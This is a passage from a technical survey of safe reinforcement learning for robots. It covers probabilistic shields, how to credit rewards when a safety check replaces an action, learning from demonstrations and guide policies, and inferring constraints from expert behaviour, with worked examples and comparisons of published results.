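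ProSh adds a risk budget *x* to the state, which is the expected future cost that the agent may still incur. The main policy chooses an action *a* together with a budget *y* for that action and everything after it. A cost critic, *Q*_b(*s*, *a*), estimates the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve after the action. A backup policy takes the action with the lowest estimate. Without discounting, one step goes as follows:

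1. The main policy proposes two actions, with a probability and a budget for each.
2. The shield raises each budget to at least *Q*_b(*s*, *a*), since according to the critic no policy can spend less.
3. It averages the budgets using the probabilities. If the average *t* is at most *x*, the proposal stands.
4. If *t* is too high, the shield moves part of the probability to the backup action *a*_b. The share it moves is
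$$w = \frac{t-x}{t-Q_b(s,a_b)}.$$
5. If even the backup action costs more than *x*, the shield selects it with certainty.
6. The agent samples an action and reaches the next state *s*′, where the budget becomes
$$x' = y - Q_b(s,a) + \min_{a'} Q_b(s',a').$$

Suppose the robot has a cost budget of 5 and is certain to propose crossing a patch, which has an expected cost of 8. Going round has a cost of 2. The share given to going round is *w* = (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5, so the robot crosses half the time and goes round the other half, and the expected cost is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

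Suppose also that the crossing has no immediate cost but leads, with equal probability, to a spot where the lowest future cost is 2 or to one where it is 14. The new budget is then 2 or 14. It rises after bad luck because *x* limits an average over possible outcomes, whereas the budget in *Sauté RL* limits the cost of each episode. ProSh therefore limits only the mean cost, and a designer who wants to limit CVaR needs an additional mechanism.

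#### The bound and its conditions

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost of a shielded policy is at most

$$\frac{x_0}{\gamma_c} + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where *x*₀ is the starting budget, γ_c is the discount factor for cost, and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The starting budget must be no lower than what the critic considers achievable. The paper states the bound in several versions with γ_c in slightly different places, which hardly matters at the value of 0.995 used in the experiments.

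The size of Δ matters far more. With γ_c = 0.995, the second term is 400Δ, so an error of 0.01 adds 4 to the bound and an error of 0.1 adds 40. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200, so an error of 0.5 makes the bound useless. One badly judged action in one state is enough to produce such an error.

The bound holds at the start of training, but it guarantees almost nothing unless the critic has already been trained. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that safety during training depends on prior knowledge of the environment. They cite results in which the error shrinks to zero, but the classical result for tabular methods requires the agent to try dangerous actions, as does Muni and colleagues' proof.

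Exploration noise adds another term. If a random policy replaces the shielded one with probability ξ at each step, the bound rises by

$$\frac{\xi\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_c)\big(1-(1-\xi)\gamma_c\big)},$$

where *c*_max is the highest cost of a step. For ξ = 0.01 and *c*_max = 1 this is about 134. The paper proposes lowering the starting budget by the same amount, which is impossible when the budget is 10. The experiments add Gaussian noise to every action, which does not fit the theorem's assumption of occasional random actions.

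Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the method can approach the highest reward possible within the budget, but their proof covers only deterministic environments. When the next state is random, the update for *x* fixes each possible outcome's share of the budget, even if a different split would earn more reward.

#### The neural version

For continuous actions, ProSh uses TD3, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm with paired critics. The main policy's update takes into account how much probability the shield will shift. In every second or third episode, the backup policy takes over at a random step, which gives the cost critic data on what the backup policy can achieve.

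Two formulas in the description of this version appear to contain typos, so anyone who implements it should check them. Step 2 needs a maximum where the description has a minimum, and the loss given for the backup policy would raise cost instead of lowering it.

The tests covered six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds. ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout training on the HalfCheetah and Hopper speed tasks, and after a short initial period on two tasks in which a robot circles inside a boundary. On the two goal-reaching tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit, but the spread across seeds extended above it. Only a PPO version of Sauté was consistently safe on these two tasks, and it received almost no reward. CPO received more reward than ProSh on both but exceeded the limit even late in training.

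These results are good for a model-free method, and better than you would expect from the bound alone. But Hamel-De le Court and colleagues chose ProSh's learning rates separately for each task, while the competing methods used a software library's default settings for each task.

### What to store when the check replaces an action

Suppose the robot proposes driving forward onto a patch and the shield makes it turn instead. The agent receives the reward for turning. Its designer has to decide whether to credit that reward to the proposed action or to the turn, and the choice affects what the policy will do if the shield fails.

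Let the critic's current estimates be 5 for driving forward and 3 for turning. The turn earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state with a discounted value of 3, so the target is 4. If the same thing happens many times, the estimates settle at these values:

| What the learner stores | Forward | Turn | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action, with the reward received | 4 | 3 | Forward |
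| The executed action, with the reward received | 5 | 4 | Forward |
| Both, with the reward received | 4 | 4 | Either |
| Both, with a penalty of −100 for the proposal | −100 | 4 | Turn |

Recovery RL stores the action its task policy proposed, even when the recovery policy executes a different one. The task policy therefore learns as if the recovery policy were part of the environment. For example, if it proposes driving forward and the recovery policy turns instead, it learns that driving forward causes a turn. It learns to avoid triggering recovery if recovery wastes time, but if recovery doesn't reduce its reward, training gives it no incentive to stop proposing dangerous actions.

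Storing only the executed action gives the learner no information about the action it proposed, though the record seems more accurate. The estimate for driving forward stays at 5, so the robot keeps proposing that action. When Thananjeyan and colleagues stored only the executed action in the block-lifting task, the agent rarely succeeded.

The safety critic, by contrast, must learn from the executed action. Suppose it gives driving forward a risk score of 0.6, and the turn that replaces it ends safely. If that safe outcome were recorded under "forward", the score would fall with each replacement until the action passed the check and the robot drove onto the patch. At every step, Recovery RL therefore records the proposed action and the reward for the task policy, and the executed action and the cost for the safety critic and recovery policy.

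Penalizing dangerous proposals discourages the policy from making them. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, agents that received −100 for each blocked action, and updated their estimates for those actions too, learned better than agents that updated only the executed action. SQRL uses a milder version, an adjustable penalty on actions that the safety critic scores above the threshold. However, a penalty also teaches the policy to avoid safe actions that the shield blocks by mistake, and the policy still disfavors them after someone corrects the shield.

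Alshiekh and colleagues consider both penalizing the blocked action and giving the blocked action and its replacement the same reward, and conclude that the shield must stay active after training in either case. If both actions get the reward received, the best policy may include unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. With a penalty, the agent learns to avoid the proposals that the shield has blocked, but the final policy may still contain other unsafe ones. A preemptive shield removes the need to decide how to reward blocked actions, since the agent chooses only from a list of safe actions, but the agent then gets no experience of choosing without the list. ProSh also needs its shield, cost critic and running budget after training.

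A policy can acceptably depend on a shield permanently if the shield is reliable, but depending on a learned check is risky. Suppose the check misses 5% of the dangerous actions the policy proposes. If the policy proposes one in 1% of steps, an average of 0.5 get through in a 1,000-step episode. If the policy has learned to rely on the check and proposes one in 20% of steps, the average is 10.

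## Using demonstrations and safe starting policies to guide exploration

If a policy rarely proposes dangerous actions, a safety check that sometimes fails has fewer of them to catch. An agent can learn such a policy from recorded behaviour before it has had any accidents. For example, if a person has steered the robot round the patches a hundred times with a joystick, the recordings contain a workable route and some indication of where not to go.

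In most of the experiments below, however, the recordings come from a trained policy or a hand-designed controller. The results seldom include the safety violations that occurred while that policy or controller was being made safe.

### Four ways to use prior behaviour

An agent with a replay buffer trains its critic by reducing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim B}\big[(y - Q_\theta(s,a))^2\big],$$

where θ stands for the critic's weights, *B* is the buffer and *y* is the target. Prior behaviour can change the policy's starting weights, the contents of the buffer, the objective, or the choice of who acts.

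**Initialising the policy.** Behaviour cloning trains the policy to give each recorded action a high probability. Reinforcement learning then continues from those weights with its usual updates. If the joystick driver turned left at the doorway in 95 of 100 recordings, the robot starts with about a 0.95 probability of turning left there. Nothing in the later updates preserves this probability, and a new critic that overestimates the value of driving forward can soon reduce it.

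The critic can also learn directly from the recordings. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni, et al., 2025) describes two versions of this approach. The first puts the recordings in the ordinary replay buffer, so 100,000 recorded transitions make up half of the data after 100,000 steps of the agent's own experience and a tenth after 900,000. The second keeps the recordings separate and typically draws half of every batch from them. If the policy starts from random weights, its first steps are as dangerous as they would be without the recordings.

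**Penalising departure from the demonstrated actions.** The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t - \omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_b(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where π_b is the demonstrator's policy and ω sets the strength of the penalty. If the demonstrator takes an action 1% of the time, a learner that always takes it pays ω ln 100, or 4.6ω, at each such step. The action has to earn at least that much more to be worth the change. The penalty restrains a policy whose critic is wrong, but it also ties the policy to a mediocre demonstrator.

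A safe policy, the guide, controls the robot for part of the time, and a student learns from the resulting transitions. The buffer then overrepresents the guide's actions. To compensate, the algorithm can weight each of the guide's transitions by the student's probability of taking that action divided by the guide's. Kim and Oh's method weights old data similarly.

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a guide policy for the first *h* steps of each episode and the student policy for the rest. The guide can be cloned from demonstrations, trained another way or scripted. Because *h* shrinks as training progresses, the student practises the end of the task first, where a poor action has less time to reduce the episode's reward. This order doesn't suit every task, because some are most dangerous at the end, such as parking a robot beside a wall.

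### Why a good start can fade

Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, started several algorithms from a near-optimal policy learned from recorded data, then continued training them in a simulator. Every algorithm, including three designed to limit performance loss, got worse in at least one of two environments. In another test on three MuJoCo tasks, ordinary SAC fell to almost random performance on two before recovering. They measured reward rather than safety, but a robot that briefly acts almost at random among hazards is unlikely to be safe.

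They attribute the problem mainly to states that the recordings do not cover. Suppose every recording turns left at the doorway, and the critic correctly values that turn at 5. No recording enters the corridor ahead, so the critic's estimate there comes from its initial weights and happens to be 8. The robot tries driving forward once and receives no reward. The target for driving forward is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and as the critic's estimate for that action moves towards 7.2, driving forward starts to look better than turning left. The robot then keeps entering the corridor until enough worse-than-predicted outcomes have corrected the critic's estimates. If the corridor contains a patch, some of those outcomes are violations.

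Algorithms that stayed close to the recorded actions mostly avoided the drop but improved slowly. Wang and colleagues then extended the jump-start idea so that either the original policy or the learner acts at each step, depending on an estimate of current performance. This greatly reduced the drop and still allowed fast learning.

A cloned policy can leave the recorded states even when it is not exploring, because its errors compound. Suppose it makes a mistake in 1% of steps on the demonstrated route and has no data on how to return. It then spends an average of about 37 steps off the route in a 100-step episode and about 114 in a 200-step episode, so doubling the length roughly triples the time in unfamiliar states. A few recordings that show how to recover from a mistake help more than additional recordings of perfect driving, and an expert's live corrections also show how to recover.

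Whether to rely on the cloned policy or on the recordings depends on which performs better. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in 63 combinations of task, dataset and pre-training method, with ten seeds each. The pretrained policy clearly outperformed the average recording in 32 combinations, and methods that stayed close to the policy did better in 24 of those. The policy did worse than the recordings in 23 others, and methods that kept reusing the recordings did better in 19 of those. A designer can compare the two averages before training starts, but both measure reward rather than safety, so a fast, careless demonstrator would score well.

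A pretrained policy therefore still needs protection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that online safety requirements apply as soon as the policy starts to collect new data. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), which fine-tunes robots for real manipulation tasks, adds a recovery policy similar to the one in Recovery RL.

### Learning only from safe behaviour

If all the recorded demonstrations are perfectly safe, every cost in the data is zero. A cost critic that outputs zero everywhere then fits the data exactly, and a safety check based on it would allow every action. Thananjeyan and colleagues avoided this by deliberately recording violations. Other methods try to infer the constraints from what the demonstrator avoids.

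Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, instead lower the value of actions that a safe behaviour policy would be unlikely to take. That policy, π_b, collects all the data and doesn't change during training. It need not perform well, but it has to vary its actions enough to explore the safe region. With a departure penalty of weight ω, the critic's target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,\omega\,\ln\sum_{a'} \tilde\pi_b(a'|s')\,e^{Q(s',a')/\omega},$$

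where the tilde means that π_b has been mixed with a small share of random actions to keep every probability above zero. Once the critic is finished, the final policy chooses actions in proportion to $\tilde\pi_b(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\omega}$.

Suppose the critic's estimates are 3 for going round a patch and 5 for crossing it. The 5 is an error, and no data will correct it because π_b never crosses. The mixture gives crossing a probability of 0.01. An ordinary Q-learning target would use the 5. With ω = 1, the sum and logarithm give 3.06, and the final policy crosses 7% of the time. With ω = 0.2, they give 4.08, and the final policy crosses more than 99% of the time. The method protects the robot only if ω is large compared with the critic's errors, and even then the final policy has some probability of crossing.

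#### Does the behaviour policy stay safe?

The claim of learning without unsafe exploration depends on π_b never leaving the safe states. Lim and colleagues call this assumption "primarily conceptual" and accept a small probability of unsafe visits in practice.

The assumption is easiest to meet in FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes, where the researchers manually set the probability of every move into a hole to zero. It is harder to meet in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and they count an angle above 9° as unsafe. There, a neural network imitates a conventional controller, with added randomness so that it explores. If such a network had a 0.001 probability of leaving the safe states at each step, 39% of 500-step episodes would include a violation.

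Lim and colleagues also build behaviour policies from recordings. They acknowledge that such a policy is not guaranteed to act safely, so they train on the recordings alone.

Across five seeds on FrozenLake, their method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning from the same behaviour. That task may make both methods look better than they are, because untried moves keep their initial value of zero and rewards are never negative. If the reward were instead −1 per step, zero would be the highest possible value, and only the departure penalty would discourage untried moves.

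On CartPole with two discrete actions, the method reached the best possible performance, while most of the competing methods failed or were unstable. With continuous actions, it still learned steadily from the imitated controller but performed poorly when it learned from recordings. Its trained policies usually had the lowest share of unsafe episodes among policies with similar returns, but this doesn't directly test the assumption about the policy that collects the data. The method suits a machine that already has a well-tested controller, since training is then about as safe as ordinary operation.

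### Safe Skill Planning

*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) presents Safe Skill Planning (SSkP), which also starts from recordings, though some of these contain violations. SSkP evaluates sequences of ten actions instead of single actions. A skill *z* is a list of ten numbers that represents such a sequence. An encoder network learns to compress recorded sequences into skills, a decoder turns skills back into actions, and a skill prior proposes skills that fit a given state.

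#### Learning risk without safe labels

Another network, the risk predictor *P*(*s*, *z*), estimates the probability that using skill *z* in state *s* leads to a violation. A state-skill pair from the recordings is labeled positive (dangerous) if a violation followed within ten steps. Zhang and Guo use positive-unlabeled learning, which treats the remaining pairs as a mixture of safe and dangerous ones. Like their contrastive method, this avoids assuming that those pairs are all safe.

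Let *D*_p be the positive pairs, *D*_u the unlabeled pairs and *h* the estimated share of dangerous pairs. *L*₁ is the mean of −log *P*, which is large when the predictor misses a danger, and *L*₀ is the mean of −log(1 − *P*), which is large when it raises an alarm. Training reduces

$$h\,L_1(D_p) + \max\big(0,\; L_0(D_u) - h\,L_0(D_p)\big).$$

*L*₀(*D*_u) is the loss from treating every unlabeled pair as safe, and subtracting *h* × *L*₀(*D*_p) removes the estimated contribution of the dangerous pairs among them. For example, if *h* is 0.1, *L*₀(*D*_u) is 0.3 and *L*₀(*D*_p) is 2, the corrected loss for safe pairs is 0.3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. The correction assumes that the unlabeled dangerous pairs resemble the labeled ones.

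Another problem is that Zhang and Guo take the skill in each recorded pair from the skill prior, not from the demonstrator's actions. For a given state, the skill therefore carries no information about why a violation did or did not follow. The predictor can learn from the recordings which states are dangerous, but it has to learn which skills are dangerous from the robot's own experience.

#### Choosing a skill

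During online training, the agent chooses a new skill every ten steps:

1. It draws 512 candidate skills from a Gaussian distribution based on its current policy.
2. The risk predictor scores them, and the agent keeps the 64 with the lowest risk.
3. It fits a new Gaussian to those 64 and repeats the search, for six rounds in all.
4. It draws one skill from the last Gaussian and carries out its ten actions, stopping early only if a violation occurs.
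5. It adds the new state-skill pairs to *D*_p or *D*_u and updates the predictor. It also trains the policy with a version of SAC that penalises departure from the skill prior.

The search is based on risk alone, so reward affects the choice only through the policy that supplies the first candidates. The agent also doesn't check again until it has taken all ten actions, which is a long time if an obstacle moves.

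#### Results

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on four MuJoCo robots that must run without falling, with one million online steps and five runs each. The 100,000 demonstration transitions came from a policy trained for ten million steps with the model-based method SMBPO.

The baselines were Recovery RL, SMBPO itself and constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ), which pre-trains its policy on the same recordings. The table shows the average reward per step divided by the number of violations, multiplied by 1,000, with standard deviations.

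| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSkP | 23.5 ± 16.0 | 173.7 ± 28.7 | 8.9 ± 1.9 | 0.72 ± 0.34 |
| Recovery RL | 13.1 ± 13.2 | 146.3 ± 22.0 | 7.1 ± 1.9 | 0.71 ± 0.24 |
| CPQ | 11.8 ± 2.2 | 92.3 ± 44.7 | 6.2 ± 0.7 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |
| SMBPO | 28.7 ± 16.7 | 147.0 ± 37.6 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |

SSkP scored highest on three robots, but its lead over the next best method was always smaller than SSkP's standard deviation. The ratio can also be misleading. SMBPO had the best score on Ant, although Zhang and Guo report that it failed to learn a good policy there. On the other three robots, SSkP had about as many violations as the next best method apart from CPQ, so its advantage was mainly higher reward. CPQ had the fewest violations but learned little. These counts exclude the demonstrator's violations during its ten million training steps.

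The risk predictor seems to help. On Ant and Hopper, performance fell when Zhang and Guo replaced the six-round search with a single round, and fell further when they removed the predictor. Using only a tenth of the recordings also lowered the score, from 23.5 to 10.1 on Ant and from 8.9 to 4.9 on Hopper.

### SaGui: a guide that learns without a task

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) use a trained policy, the safe guide (SaGui), instead of recordings. The guide learns in a controlled environment, such as a simulator or laboratory, where violations are acceptable. This environment supplies costs but no task reward, so one guide can later help student agents with different tasks.

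Without a task, the guide might learn to stand still, so Yang and colleagues reward it for the distance it moves at each step and for varying its actions, subject to a cost budget. A guide trained without the distance reward was also safe but explored a smaller area, and its students needed more experience to perform well.

#### From the laboratory to the task

The guide uses only the part of the state that matters for safety, such as the positions of the robot and the hazards. The student also observes the goal. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the controlled environment is also safe in the real task under three conditions:

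- The robot has the same actions in both.
- The cost budget in the controlled environment is no higher than in the real task.
- Any policy that uses only the safety-related part of the state has the same expected future cost in both.

The proof depends mostly on the last condition. That condition might not hold on a more slippery floor, where the same steering could carry the robot onto a patch. "Safe" refers to the mean cost, so the proof does not limit the tail of the cost distribution.

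The student learns the task with an adjustable multiplier λ on cost, and the same λ rewards it for imitating the guide:

$$r' = r + \lambda\,\log \pi_{\mathrm{guide}}(a|s).$$

Suppose the guide gives turning left a probability of 0.5 and driving forward 0.01. With λ = 1, turning left earns 3.9 more imitation reward than driving forward. Once the student's costs are within budget and λ has fallen to 0.1, the difference is 0.39. As the student becomes safer, it can therefore depart from the guide instead of staying tied to a policy that contains no information about the task.

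#### When the guide takes over

Yang and colleagues' control-switch rule has the student start every episode and the guide take over after the first step with a cost, until the episode ends. An alternative rule, linear-decay, steadily lowers the guide's probability of acting during training. The algorithm weights transitions to correct for the difference between guide and student, and caps the weights so that a few transitions cannot dominate an update.

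Control-switch lets the student act first and brings in the guide only after an unsafe step, so it would not protect a robot that its first collision would destroy. Jump-start methods begin with the guide and hand control to the student afterwards.

The tests used three Safety Gym navigation tasks with ten seeds. Only SaGui with control-switch and expert-guided policy optimisation (EGPO) behaved safely throughout training. Linear-decay failed to keep behaviour safe on the two harder tasks. EGPO had an advantage because its expert was a policy already trained on the real task. Its student was unsafe without the expert, whereas SaGui's student could act safely alone.

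Yang and colleagues also pre-trained CPO and SAC agents with the guide's reward and then let them continue on the real task, but this initialisation did not improve safety. Further tests showed why both policies need to act. The student broke the limit early in training when it acted alone, and it did not learn a safe, high-performing policy from the safe data collected when only the guide acted.

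The results do not include the guide's training. Yang and colleagues argue that the burden of this training becomes negligible if one guide serves many tasks. This is reasonable for computing time and simulated violations, but violations on a physical robot would still do damage, regardless of how many students benefit later.

### Policy priors with a learned model

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a model-based method that switches to the safe policy before a cost occurs. SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the next state and counts their disagreement as extra cost, which raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.

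The starting policy, or policy prior, is cautious and comes from a simulator or recordings. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior. If the sum reaches the budget, the algorithm takes the prior's action instead. For example, if the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 2, the robot may take an action with an estimated cost of 2.5 but not one with an estimated cost of 3.5.

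Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. The proof requires a safe prior policy and a model whose uncertainty estimates cover the true dynamics, a condition that is hard to verify for neural networks. In their experiments, SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. Across five seeds on a real remote-controlled race car, it also stayed within budget and earned about twice the reward of its prior policy.

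SaGui doesn't need such a model, but its guide steps in only after the robot incurs its first safety cost. SOOPER can act earlier because it uses its model to estimate the costs that the prior policy would incur from states the robot has not yet visited.

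## Learning safety constraints from expert behaviour and feedback

Most of these guides and starting policies still depend on a hand-written cost function, which can be harder to write than the reward. A courier company can easily reward its robot for each delivery, but its experienced drivers may be unable to list everything they avoid on the way. Their recorded trips still contain evidence of what they avoid, because a driver who keeps taking a slower route probably has a reason.

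Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers constraints from expert demonstrations. It assumes that the designer knows the reward function but not the cost function, and that the demonstrations respect the unknown constraints.

### The ICRL loop

Malik and co-workers published a widely used version in 2021, and Yoo and Seo (2025), in *DIAL*, build on it. A neural network ζ(*s*, *a*) estimates the probability that an action is allowed, and 1 − ζ serves as the cost. For a whole trajectory τ, the method multiplies the values for all its steps to get ζ(τ). It then assumes that the expert follows each trajectory with probability

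$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)/\beta}\,\zeta(\tau)}{Z(\zeta)},$$

where *r*(τ) is the total reward and *Z* adds up the numerator over all possible trajectories. A larger β means that the expert chases reward less strictly. Training looks for the ζ that makes the demonstrations most probable.

Suppose crossing a patch earns a reward of 10 and going round it earns 9. With β = 1 and no constraint, the model gives the expert a 27% chance of going round on each trip. If the expert went round on all 20 recorded trips, the probability of that record is about 4 in a trillion without a constraint and 1 if crossing is forbidden.

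Adding up every possible trajectory is impractical, so the method uses the agent's own behaviour to estimate *Z*:

1. The agent trains a policy for the known reward under the current learned cost, usually with a Lagrange multiplier and a budget just above zero.
2. It runs the policy and records the trajectories.
3. It changes ζ in the direction
$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\omega(\tau)\,\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big].$$
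4. It returns to step 1 with the new cost.

The expert's trajectories raise ζ and the agent's lower it. These effects cancel where both go equally often, but where only the agent goes, ζ falls and the cost rises. The weight ω corrects for changes in ζ since the agent recorded its trajectories.

In the first round, the robot has no reason to avoid the patch and drives across it. The update then penalises crossing, and in the next round the robot may try to cut a corner, which the expert also avoids. Because the agent has to do what the expert avoids before the loop can penalise it, this training belongs in a simulator unless something else protects the robot.

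Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object to judging a whole trajectory by the product of its step scores, because one unfamiliar step can give an otherwise good trajectory a low score. Even if every step scores 0.99, a 100-step trajectory scores only 0.37. They also point out that, conversely, a trajectory with a high enough reward can look promising even though the network has low confidence in many of its steps.

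### What the demonstrations leave open

Suppose a robot on a small grid loses one point of reward per move. It starts at the bottom left and has to reach the bottom right. The expert always takes the middle row.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Never visited | Never visited | Never visited |
| **Middle** | Visited | Visited | Visited |
| **Bottom** | Start | Never visited | Goal |

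The direct route along the bottom takes two moves, the route along the middle row takes four, and the route along the top takes six. The expert gives up two points to avoid the bottom centre, which suggests that this cell is dangerous. Avoiding the top row doesn't show whether it is dangerous, because that route would be slower even if it were safe. The expert's behaviour is therefore consistent with a constraint on the bottom centre alone and with one that also covers the top row.

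Papadopoulos and Vouros explain that ICRL looks for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the demonstrations. Likelihood alone does not favour the smallest set. If the bottom centre is forbidden, β = 1 and only the two remaining direct routes are counted, the top route has a probability of about 12% on each trip. The probability that twenty trips all avoid it is therefore 8%, and forbidding the top row raises this to 100%. Training therefore adds a regulariser, a term that discourages unnecessary constraints. Its weight affects how much unvisited ground the agent treats as forbidden, and Papadopoulos and Vouros tried eight weights when tuning ICRL.

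The inference also depends on the reward being right. Suppose the bottom centre cell is muddy and takes five times as long to cross, but the reward counts moves instead of time. An expert who avoids the cell because it is slow would then appear to be avoiding a danger.

These mistakes matter most when the task changes. If the next goal is in the top row, the smallest constraint lets the robot drive there even if the row contains a stairwell, while the larger constraint makes the task impossible even if the row is safe. Demonstrations of several tasks help, because an expert who visits the top row for another delivery shows that it is allowed. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives statistical and geometric conditions under which a constraint learned this way keeps the agent safe on unseen tasks, though the analysis ignores errors from limited data.

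The constraint that ICRL recovers may also differ from the rule the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) identifies it as the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, including those in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. A careful expert never drives towards a wall at that speed from closer than 2 metres, so the learned constraint covers those states as well as the collision itself. This gives useful early warning, but the constraint then depends on the robot's brakes. It would be needlessly strict for a robot with brakes four times as strong, which could stop in half a metre, and too lax on a slippery floor.

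### Whether a penalty would do

There is a simple argument that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, can do what ICRL does. In ICRL, the agent maximises *r* − λ*c*, where *r* is the known reward, *c* is the learned cost and λ is a multiplier. If the cost network can output any non-negative number, it can learn the product *p* = λ*c* directly. The task is then to find the penalty *p* that makes *r* − *p* explain the expert's behaviour. This removes the search for λ and leaves only a penalty and a policy to train.

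The argument is sound for the demonstrated task, but a fixed penalty may fail on another. A penalty of 2 keeps the robot off the patch when crossing saves 1 point, but not when a new task makes crossing worth 5 points. With a separate constraint, λ would rise again until the robot stopped crossing. That is a reason to keep the constraint, but doing so can take more computation. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* acknowledges this about its own method, which replaces the inner loop of inverse reinforcement learning with constrained training.

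### SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros propose Safe Q Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (SafeQIL), a model-free method that builds on SAC. It lowers the critic's estimates in states that do not resemble the demonstrations, rather than using an explicit constraint.

#### The discriminator and the bound

The method trains a discriminator φ(*s*) towards 1 on states from the demonstrations and towards 0 on states from the agent's replay buffer, so that φ(*s*) estimates the probability that a state came from the demonstrations. It then uses log φ(*s*) as a safety reward, which is near zero in states that resemble the demonstrations and strongly negative in states that don't.

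The agent also looks up the demonstrated state most similar to its own. If *r*\* is the reward recorded there and (*s*′\*, *a*′\*) the state and action that followed, the local bound is

$$\hat Q = r^* + \gamma\,Q(s'^*,a'^*).$$

For each transition in the agent's buffer, leaving out the entropy bonus, the critic reduces

$$(1-\varphi)\max(Q-\hat Q,0)^2 + (1-\varphi)(Q-y_s)^2 + \varphi\,(Q-y_r)^2,$$

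where *y*ₛ = log φ + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the target with the safety reward and *y*ᵣ = *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) the target with the task reward. Here φ and *Q* without arguments refer to the current state and action. In familiar states the last term dominates and the agent learns much as SAC does. In unfamiliar states, the other terms lower the estimate. The critic also trains on the demonstrations themselves, which make up half of the data in each update.

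Suppose the robot is on a patch where φ = 0.2. The task reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the critic's estimate for the next state is 10. The safety target is then 7.4 and the task target is 10, so without the bound the value estimate would settle at 7.9. The nearest demonstration has a reward of 1 and a next value of 5, which gives a bound of 5.5. Adding the bound lowers the estimate to 6.8. This is still above 5.5 because the bound is soft, and a large enough predicted reward can outweigh it.

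Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that values away from the demonstrations stay below those of the nearest demonstrated states, but only if a yes-or-no test decides which states are safe. They acknowledge that the result can fail if a probability replaces that test, as it does in the algorithm. The proof also assumes that no policy does better than the demonstrator from a demonstrated state, which is doubtful when the demonstrator is a person steering with a keyboard.

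Similarity here means cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two state vectors and ignores their lengths. A state with every obstacle reading at 0.2 therefore perfectly matches one with every reading at 0.8. The paper's formula selects the demonstration with the lowest cosine similarity, which is the least similar one. This appears to be a slip, which anyone implementing the method should check.

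Like a constraint fitted to the grid, the discriminator cannot distinguish a safe cell that the expert had no reason to visit from a dangerous one, because it measures only whether a state is familiar. The penalty also remains when the agent behaves well. If the agent visited every state as often as the expert, the ideal discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere, giving a penalty of log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

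#### Results against a human demonstrator

The tests used four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task, a person recorded 40 zero-cost trajectories by keyboard. Every method was trained with three seeds and then tested over 40 episodes. The baselines were ICRL with two sets of training parameters; VICRL, a variational version that infers a distribution over constraints; and SAC-GAIL, which imitates the expert by using a discriminator's output as its reward. Each table cell gives reward and cost.

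| Agent | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
| SAC, no constraint | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |
| ICRL, original parameters | 23.2 / 62.6 | 28.4 / 177.9 | 0.3 / 222.0 | 0.0 / 203.1 |
| ICRL, VICRL's parameters | −0.5 / 42.8 | 8.2 / 34.1 | −15.8 / 145.9 | 1.2 / 178.8 |
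| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −9.1 / 55.8 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 0.8 / 88.0 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30% lower than that of unconstrained SAC on PointGoal1 and at least 75% lower on the other tasks. It was also lower than that of both versions of ICRL on every task. VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently reduces cost compared with VICRL. The difference on CarPush2 was negligible, and VICRL's reward collapsed on both car tasks, so SafeQIL may still be the better compromise between reward and cost on those two tasks.

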